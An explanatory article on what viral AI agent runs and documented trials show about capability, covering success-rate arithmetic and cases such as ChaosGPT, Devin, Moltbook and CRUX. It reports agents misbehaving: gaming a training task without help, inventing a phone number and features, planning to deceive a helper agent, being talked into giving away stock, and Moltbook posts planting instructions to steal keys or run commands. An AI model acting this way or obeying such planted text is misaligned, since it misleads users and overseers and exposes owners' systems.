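# Viral AI agent demonstrations and what they show about real capability

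## What a single agent run can and cannot prove

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. For example, an agent can open a hotel's booking system and change a reservation, rather than just explain how, as a chatbot would. People use agents to write software, handle customer requests and operate websites, but most of the public knows them from a few widely shared runs in which an agent did something astonishing or terrible. One run is real evidence, but it supports narrower conclusions than viewers usually assume, as simple arithmetic shows.

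The line between agents and other software is blurry. *AI Agents That Matter*, a Princeton-led critique of agent testing, points out that a thermostat counts as an agent under the traditional definition, and treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it works in a complex environment with little supervision, and if the model, rather than a fixed program, determines what happens next.

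### From goal to finished result

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a hotel reservation from Friday to Saturday. A model alone can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps would work for a booking.

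The scaffold combines the traveller's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, in this case probably a command to look up the reservation. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. Over the next few rounds, the model might call tools to search for Saturday rooms, then check the hotel's rules on changes, then make the change. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, in this case a confirmation that the booking is now for Saturday.

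An agent may say it has completed a task when it hasn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A screen recording usually shows only part of the transcript and doesn't show the database.

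The loop also explains why a result always depends on the scaffold as well as the model. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to keep some of it and drop the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gap for a later model, with best scores of 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, stands by both numbers.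 The standard scaffold compares models on equal terms, while the other measures how well a model does with features its maker designed for it.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out an agent's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and retries. Poor elicitation can make a strong model look weak.

### The kinds of evidence

A viral demonstration is a publicised agent run, staged or selected for attention, whose conditions nobody has fully reported. An open-world evaluation is a documented trial of an agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks. Evaluators judge it mainly by reading a record of what the agent did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues proposed the term in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), and had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. An incident is an unplanned harmful or unauthorised action by an agent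 in use or under test.

An agent benchmark compares agents on a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring rule. Some benchmark results are time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. All benchmark results raise the question of construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An uplift study compares what people achieve with AI and without it.

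### Ceiling, average and reliability

Someone who asks whether an agent is "capable" of changing hotel bookings could mean at least three things. They could be asking about its ceiling, the best it can do with ample budget, attempts and help. They could be asking about its average performance, the share of ordinary attempts that succeed. Or they could be thinking of putting it in charge of the front desk, and so need to know its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds when given the same or a similar task again.

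An agent's average success rate can be far from both the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 service tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked the final state of the records, so a polite closing message was not enough to pass. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, succeeded in 51.7% of all attempts, and solved 10.9% of the tasks all 20 times. A press release could truthfully use any of these figures. Claude Opus 5, which had the best average at 66.5%, solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found a similar gap with only three attempts per task. Scores for solving a task at least once were two to three times as high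 as scores for solving it every time.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that measuring the most an agent can do is useful, even though it gives a very flattering picture of the agent. What an agent can do under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and institutions need the warning. For that purpose, a human can legitimately clear a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed server during the run. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that a one-off success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

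The ceiling on an agent's ability is hard to measure because nobody knows when testers have elicited everything it can do. One developer's safety framework, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A genuine success demonstrates both, but an agent that fails may still have the ability, as the puzzle-game scores illustrate.

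Reliability has received less attention than the other two. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but reliability improved only slightly. The distinction between capability and reliability disappears at a success rate of 100%, but below that it matters whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but an unacceptable autonomous system.

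### What an agent tends to do

An agent that can do something won't necessarily do it unprompted. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, call what a system tends to do its propensities, as opposed to its capabilities. In theory, more of an ability only helps, whereas a propensity such as risk aversion has a suitable range for each task, and an agent can fail by having too much or too little of it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) develops a mathematical model of propensities that includes a standard model of ability as a special case.

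Romero and colleagues recommend using system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, to shift where a model falls on these scales. If a few lines of instruction can do that, a video of an agent plotting something sinister means little until viewers have seen its instructions. If someone told the agent to plot, the video shows at most that it is able to do so.

A single run sometimes reveals behaviour that nobody asked for. During the iPhone app trial, Apple's form required a phone number and the agent made one up, though it had earlier asked for help with missing credentials. The evaluators had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this may have encouraged the invention. One run cannot show whether the agent tends to invent data or was reacting to the wording of the task.

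### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding on each try at a task, and that tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers write as pass@k. The chance that all k tries succeed is p^k, which they write as pass^k. The two labels are easy to confuse, and mixing them up can make an unreliable agent look reliable, or the reverse.

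| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | All 10 tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes ten jobs in a row only about a third of the time. If sixty people each try an agent that fails 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%, and on average three will. If those three post their recordings and the other 57 post nothing, the public sees only successes without anyone having lied.

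The denominator is the number of attempts or uses from which a reported success or failure came. In the best case for a demonstration, the denominator is one because somebody decided in advance to make a single attempt and report it either way, and it worked. If the agent's success rate, p, were below 5%, a success would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so p is at least 5% at one-sided 95% confidence. The result supports no stronger statistical conclusion, so the recording is compatible with both an agent that nearly always fails and one that never fails.

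The 5% lower limit no longer holds when the number of attempts is unknown. If the success was the only one in 60 tries, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of about 0.09%, and for one in 1,000 tries it is about 0.005%. With no limit on the number of tries, the lower limit approaches zero, and the run shows only that success is possible. Unreported failures also make a success less useful for telling a good agent from a bad one. In a single attempt that would be reported whatever the outcome, an agent with a 50% success rate is ten times as likely to succeed as one with a 5% rate. If sixty people try and any success gets posted, a post is nearly certain for the better agent and 95% likely for the worse one, so seeing a post hardly helps tell them apart.

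Research papers have this problem too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that they too often base a success rate on a single run and too rarely report how many runs they used. A researcher who counts every run can establish more than a lower limit. From N runs with C successes, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one success in k tries as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. With one success in 20 runs and k = 10, the share is one half. Treating the observed 5% rate as the true chance of success on each try would give about 40%, and estimates made that way are too low on average over repeated experiments.

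An agent that fails 20 times out of 20 may still be able to do the task. Its success rate p could be as high as about 14%, the largest value that would still produce such a streak at least 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05. At that rate, if sixty users each tried the agent once, at least one would very likely see it succeed. Medicine has a similar problem with estimating risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* describes a rule for surgeons that the statistician Hanley published in 1983: if none of n patients suffers a complication, the risk may still be as high as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves this shortcut for samples above 30, though at 20 it gives 15%, close to the 14% calculated above.

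Another reason to distrust an agent's repeated failures is that the test may be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

### Why tries are rarely independent

These calculations all assume independent tries with one constant success rate, a condition that textbooks such as Stine and Foster's *Statistics for Business* attach to intervals of this type and that agents seldom meet. If Qwen3.8-27B's average of 51.7% were its success rate on every task, it would have about a two-in-a-million chance of completing a given task 20 times out of 20. Li and colleagues observed it doing so on 10.9% of tasks. It should also have solved practically every task at least once, but it never solved 10.6% of them. The average combines tasks that the agent nearly always gets right, tasks that it nearly always gets wrong, and a middle group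 where luck matters.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work. On one class of task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts exactly as often as it succeeded all three times, so it got each task right either every time or never. On another class, 11 of the 13 agents did not get any task right in all three attempts, and their failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

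Such mixtures make lucky successes rarer than the formula predicts, and unbroken streaks more common. Ten successes in a row on one booking are good evidence that the agent can handle that booking, but only weak evidence that it can handle the next customer's. If sixty people each try the agent on a different task, the success that reaches the public probably comes from one of the easier tasks.

The success rate can also change as people rewrite their prompts after a failure, copy a trick from someone else, or wait for the company to update the model. A user who fails 59 times and succeeds on the sixtieth may have been lucky, or may have found the instructions the agent needed, in which case its success rate with them could be 90%. Ten fresh runs with the final prompt would give strong evidence of which it was. An agent still at 5% would fail all ten about 60% of the time, while an agent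 at 90% would practically never do so.

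## Viral demonstrations: ChaosGPT, Devin, Moltbook and a mathematical proof

Anyone who sees a striking agent run can ask who set the goal, how many attempts there were, what people contributed, whether outsiders can check the output, and what the publicity left out. The answers vary widely across four famous demonstrations. ChaosGPT alarmed people in 2023 but achieved almost nothing. In September 2026, a group of agents at OpenAI solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

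### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity and posted a video of what it did. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that was one of the first popular scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained that chatbots at the time usually waited for a new prompt after each answer, while Auto-GPT needed only a high-level goal. The user entered a name, a character and a list of goals. Auto-GPT then ran the usual loop of tool calls and results, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and could search Google, save files or start a second agent to help. The user also switched on "continuous" mode, which keeps the loop running until the agent has accomplished its goals.

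Everything sinister in the ChaosGPT video began with the user's instructions. The user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, and told it to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The agent searched for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then started a helper agent, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching Google. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reported that its total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

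Neither outlet reports how many runs the user made before publishing this one. That hardly matters for the menacing plans, because the user had asked for them. The video is also a poor guide to what agents could do in 2023, because it isn't clear which model the agent used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5. Vice mentions GPT-3.5 only for the helper, and describes the project as showing the state of the art in public GPT models, which by then was the stronger GPT-4.

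The Center for AI Safety had a better reason to take the episode seriously. It accepted that such agents planned badly and repeated their mistakes, but argued that one of the first things anyone did with Auto-GPT was ask it to destroy humanity. If an agent ever becomes capable of severe harm, one such request could be enough to cause it. This argument is about what people will ask agents to do, and a single video is quite good evidence of that.

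### Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as "the first AI software engineer", with videos of it building a website, fixing bugs and completing a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork "and it could do those too!", but did not say how many it had tried.

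The Upwork video soon drew criticism. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared it with the original job listing. The client had asked for instructions on running a piece of software on a cloud server, and Devin did not deliver them. Some of the bugs Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written.

Cognition also reported in its announcement that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. That was about seven times the previous best result without help, 1.96%. Devin still failed on 86% of the issues, which viewers could not have guessed from the videos.

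Answer.AI, an AI research lab, then used Devin for a month on its own work and published the full list of tasks in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour and needed only a few minutes of a person's time. It also built a planet tracker for a team member who gave all the instructions by phone. But when the team asked for a setup that a hosting service didn't support, Devin spent over a day on it and made up features that didn't exist. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself or herself in about 90 minutes. The team couldn't predict which tasks would work, even when a new task resembled an earlier success.

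Twenty tasks is a small sample. Even if Answer.AI had drawn them at random, which it hadn't, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. Several tasks involved nbdev, a specialised tool that the team relies on, and team members judged the results themselves. They counted one research task as a success although its sample code wasn't fully correct. Tangermann nevertheless wrote in *Blame Devin* that Devin was "astonishingly bad at its job". The 15% success rate was close to the benchmark score that Cognition had published at launch. The tasks were so different that this may be a coincidence, but someone who relied on that score instead of the videos would have had roughly the right expectations.

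None of this shows how well coding agents work now. In a later review, which the technology company WWT republished, Cognition reported that the rate at which developers merged Devin's code into their projects had doubled in a year. The figure comes from Devin's vendor, and some of the gain may reflect users learning which tasks to give it. Still, by January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht could have AI build an entire social network and plausibly say that no human had written a line of its code.

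### Moltbook

Schlicht's network, Moltbook, opened on 28 January 2026. It looks like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and humans are only supposed to read. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and can manage files, email and calendars.

A person has to set up the agent and tell it to join Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes what happens next. A file called SOUL.md gives the agent its personality. Another, SKILL.md, comes from Moltbook and contains rules for using the site and suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every four hours or more. The agent reads the forum, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. It posts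 by sending a command to the site's servers. People could send the same command themselves, and Moltbook had no way to distinguish their posts from an agent's.

Within days, agents on Moltbook appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and started discussing how to talk in private. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces closed to humans, and described the site as "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" means a runaway acceleration of AI progress. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that by the following week Karpathy had also called the site a "dumpster fire".

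The post that Karpathy shared came from a human pretending to be a bot, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted by Business Today (2026). *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes how a researcher checked the three most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

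The number of agents on Moltbook was also misleading. The security company Wiz found an unprotected database behind the site, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani about directing a single agent to register a million accounts, so one person may account for most of the total and distort the average. Until Moltbook fixed the database, anyone could also rewrite existing posts, so a screenshot from the first few days is weak evidence of what an account originally posted.

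### How much of Moltbook was human?

Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person will post irregularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

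Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account in the ambiguous range, but such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a security shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the wording of SKILL.md. The origin of the posts about secret languages remained unclear.

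These numbers are less reliable than they look. Li had no accounts with known authors to test the method on, and had to leave out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. The method can also fail to identify agents that are running without human involvement. An agent that posts at a random half of its heartbeats would score about 0.7, which is in the ambiguous range, and a two-day outage can push an otherwise regular account above 1. Li's main check on the method was which accounts came back first after the shutdown. Li reports in one place that the human-influenced accounts did, but elsewhere in the paper that the heartbeat-driven accounts did. Human involvement was clearly common, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share.

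The origin of Crustafarianism shows how hard it is to settle even one case. Li thought the founding post, which advertised 63 seats for prophets, read like human comedy. But Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* recorded a claim by someone who said they owned the agent that it had started the religion's forum "while I slept". That claim is unproven because it rests on the person's word, though an irregular posting history doesn't refute it.

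Part of the disagreement is about what counts as human involvement. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes an expert who said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That description fits a person who fakes a post by writing a manifesto and having an agent submit it, but it also fits a person who tells an agent to join a forum and then ignores it for a week, without faking any posts.

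### What was real about it

The writer Scott Alexander made a good early case on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that much of Moltbook was authentic. His own agent joined the site and wrote comments much like everyone else's, and comments were arriving too quickly for humans to have typed them all. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out to Huamani that models learn from both Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent on a Reddit for AIs will naturally write something that resembles both. This makes it more likely that agents wrote even the strange posts, and less likely that those posts revealed a plot.

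In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggested looking for real causes and real effects. If an agent complains about a cryptocurrency project and then avoids such projects, the complaint reveals something about how it behaves elsewhere. If agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop using tools that day.

Researchers found little evidence that Moltbook's agents influenced one another. *Mind Viruses* (2026) traced a post that asked every agent to write about daily life with its human and to repeat the invitation in future posts. Most of its apparent spread came from seven bots posting copies in sync. Some ordinary agents also followed the instruction, but there was no sign that their copies persuaded others, and the activity died out soon after the bots stopped. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents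 interacted on a huge scale without developing lasting leaders or shared points of reference. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents rarely argued or returned each other's attention, and that a change in the site's hard rules could alter their behaviour overnight. The instructions that people wrote therefore seem to have mattered far more than anything the agents told each other. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo" of agents interacting at scale, which is fair if it means an early demonstration of a very limited capability.

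Moltbook's security problems were real regardless of who wrote the posts. Wiz's researchers could read 35,000 email addresses, the access keys of 1.5 million agents, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. They could also have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read, and many of those agents had access to their owners' files. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) quotes Karpathy calling Moltbook "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale", a judgement that has held up better than the remark about science fiction.

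*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and found 18.28% of them harmful. That figure may be too high, because about 70% of the harmful posts fell into a "manipulative" category that the researchers warn may be too broad. A more reliable figure is the 1.48% of posts that were openly malicious, which a security expert also reviewed by hand. These included attempts to steal passwords and keys, and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. An agent that follows such an instruction does the same damage whether a bot or a person wrote it. The study did not count how many agents fell for these attempts.

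### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether, under these equations, speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

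OpenAI's own account gives people a larger part in the proof than the short version of the story, in which about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Staff had heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups of agents tried to prove and to disprove that the flow stays smooth. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups. The group that found the proof had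 received this kind of guidance.

The agents also had a strategy to build on, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had made related equations break down by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the outside force they used was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. The remaining step was to make that force smooth.

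All this affects who deserves credit for the proof, but not whether it is right. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so people only have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Viewers can't learn much from Devin's Upwork video without knowing how many other jobs Devin had tried. A correct proof shows what a system can do at its best, even if a thousand earlier attempts failed. However, that system includes the model, the thousands of copies, the expert staff and the budget.

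The proof is much less informative about reliability and cost. OpenAI does not report how far the agents got on the other five Millennium problems before staff moved them, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the model isn't public. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

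Credit for the proof is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI models to work on closely related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the proof after learning of the pair's unpublished approach. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was released. In its announcement, OpenAI did not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

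The result is hardest to extend to work that no computer can check. In mathematics, software can reject wrong proofs however many the agents produce, so it makes sense to pay for thousands of attempts in the hope of one success. If 10,000 agents each drafted a merger plan, one might be brilliant, but somebody would have to read them all and might still pick the wrong one.

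## Long documented trials of agents in real settings

Most work is more like the merger plan than the proof. In open-world evaluations, people study how an agent did such work as well as what it produced, despite the effort this takes.

### What separates an evaluation from a spectacle

Kapoor and colleagues classify trials by five criteria: openness, task length, number of tasks, human intervention and method of judging. A trial is open if the agent works among live users and services rather than in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Each task should be long enough to take a person days or weeks, and there should be few enough tasks for someone to inspect each run closely. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators should judge the agent mainly by reading the record of its actions (log analysis) rather than by a single average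 score.

No single criterion is decisive, and two of the best-known trials took place in sandboxes. The ChaosGPT run would meet some of the criteria, since the agent had access to the live internet and one goal, but it lacked a systematic public account of what the agent did and what people did for it. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same rule to more serious work, such as the project in which Anthropic's agents found real security flaws in the Firefox browser. The aim was to fix Firefox, and such a project counts as an evaluation only if somebody documents the agents' role.

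Few trials fully meet that standard. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten trials from February 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that almost every published trial lacks a clear statement of the ability being tested, a record of human help, public logs, or costs reported alongside the results.

The record of human help matters because help can decide the outcome, and someone who hears only about a success could overestimate what the agent can do alone. In one of the ten trials, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both failed and produced solutions that gamed the task. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and its network could carry out multi-step calculations that were not in its training.

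### A shop, a video game and a village

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop made substantial losses, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to poor planning, hallucinations (invented facts) and excessive discounts.

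In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and more locations, and reported a profit every week. Wall Street Journal staff tried to break the agent and talked it into giving away its inventory. According to a Futurism headline that Kapoor and colleagues cite, the agent went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

These results are compatible, because an agent can make money selling snacks to colleagues and still lose everything when customers want it to fail. The weekly profit is harder to interpret because Anthropic has not disclosed what the agent cost to run. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models, since Anthropic expanded the business at the same time.

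Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna's job includes hiring human employees, designing the brand and choosing the products. Mistakes there can have more serious consequences than in an office shop, where the worst outcome was giving away some snacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic started Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. The agent could navigate menus, fight battles and advance the story, but it got stuck in one area, Mt. Moon, for about 80 hours, while most children can finish the whole game in about 25 hours. Because the run was live, viewers saw the agent wandering in circles, which an edited video could have left out.

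The organisation AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025. In it, several agents, each with a computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity, organising events and finding subscribers for a newsletter. The project costs about $50,000 a year. The agents have invented facts, repeated useless steps and struggled with ordinary on-screen buttons and menus, and they once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better and could keep a project going for several weeks.

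### A compiler and a browser

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had built a C compiler from scratch in two weeks for about $20,000. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, and much of the world's basic software is written in C. The agents' compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests designed for GCC, a standard compiler. It could also compile the video game Doom and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers.

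The compiler had serious weaknesses too. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines of code, the agents' bug fixes started to break things that had worked. The first problem a user reported on the project's public page was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the short program that beginners write first.

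A month earlier, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had let hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents work on a web browser for a week without interruption. They wrote over a million lines of code, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $50,000. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for everyday use. One user reported that building it from the published code failed with 32 errors and that no stable version existed.

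The number of agents is also less impressive than it sounds, because the swarm did the effective work of only two or three agents when Lin first organised them as equals. It became productive only after Lin arranged them in a hierarchy.

Observers disagreed sharply about the compiler despite having largely the same facts. Enthusiasts compared it with what earlier agents could do and saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues criticize the experiments because the ability being tested was not stated. Both projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for a week or more on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software other people could rely on.

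Tests written by people also helped. GCC's test suite was useful for the compiler in some of the same ways that Lean was for the Navier–Stokes proof, because the agents could check at any time whether their latest change worked. In another trial, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, in about a week for $1,100. The result covered 94% of the original's functions, but programmers who examined it found security limitations and pointed out that the project had relied heavily on existing test suites. Tests cover only what somebody thought to check, which often leaves out security, speed and whether a person could maintain the code.

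### CRUX #1: an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started the CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such trials and document them properly. They plan a new trial every month or two, according to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research lab's digest.

In the first trial, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test coding, so that was the least interesting part. The agent also had to obtain security certificates, publish a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's questionnaires and respond to the reviewers. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, the scaffold that many Moltbook agents used, and had its own virtual Mac, email account and developer account. The evaluators spent about eight hours and $50 on the set-up, including two rehearsals that stopped before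 submitting anything to Apple.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app called Breathe Easy, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, because the evaluators had set the agent to check every five minutes.

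Partway through the wait, the agent began handing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, though nobody had asked it to save money. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

People stepped in five times, and Kapoor and colleagues count four of those as unavoidable. OpenClaw crashed once and needed a manual restart, Apple does not let software approve its login prompts, and the evaluators had reserved the final release decision for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find login details it had already received. After a team member suggested reusing them, it searched its files, found a stored access key and carried on.

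The other mistake was the invented phone number, which the agent chose from a range reserved for fiction. The evaluators monitored the run daily but found the number only when they reviewed the logs. Apple approved the app despite the number, and also missed, or didn't mind, a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality. Because Apple raised no substantive objections, the trial did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

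CRUX #1 was a single planned attempt, after rehearsals that could not have succeeded, so on its own it supports a success rate of at least 5%. A 5% rate would be poor for a developer who needed one particular app published, but it could be acceptable to a spammer. At $25 a try, each published app would cost about $500, plus the time spent waiting for Apple. The evaluators warned Apple four weeks before they published.

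### CRUX #2: two research papers

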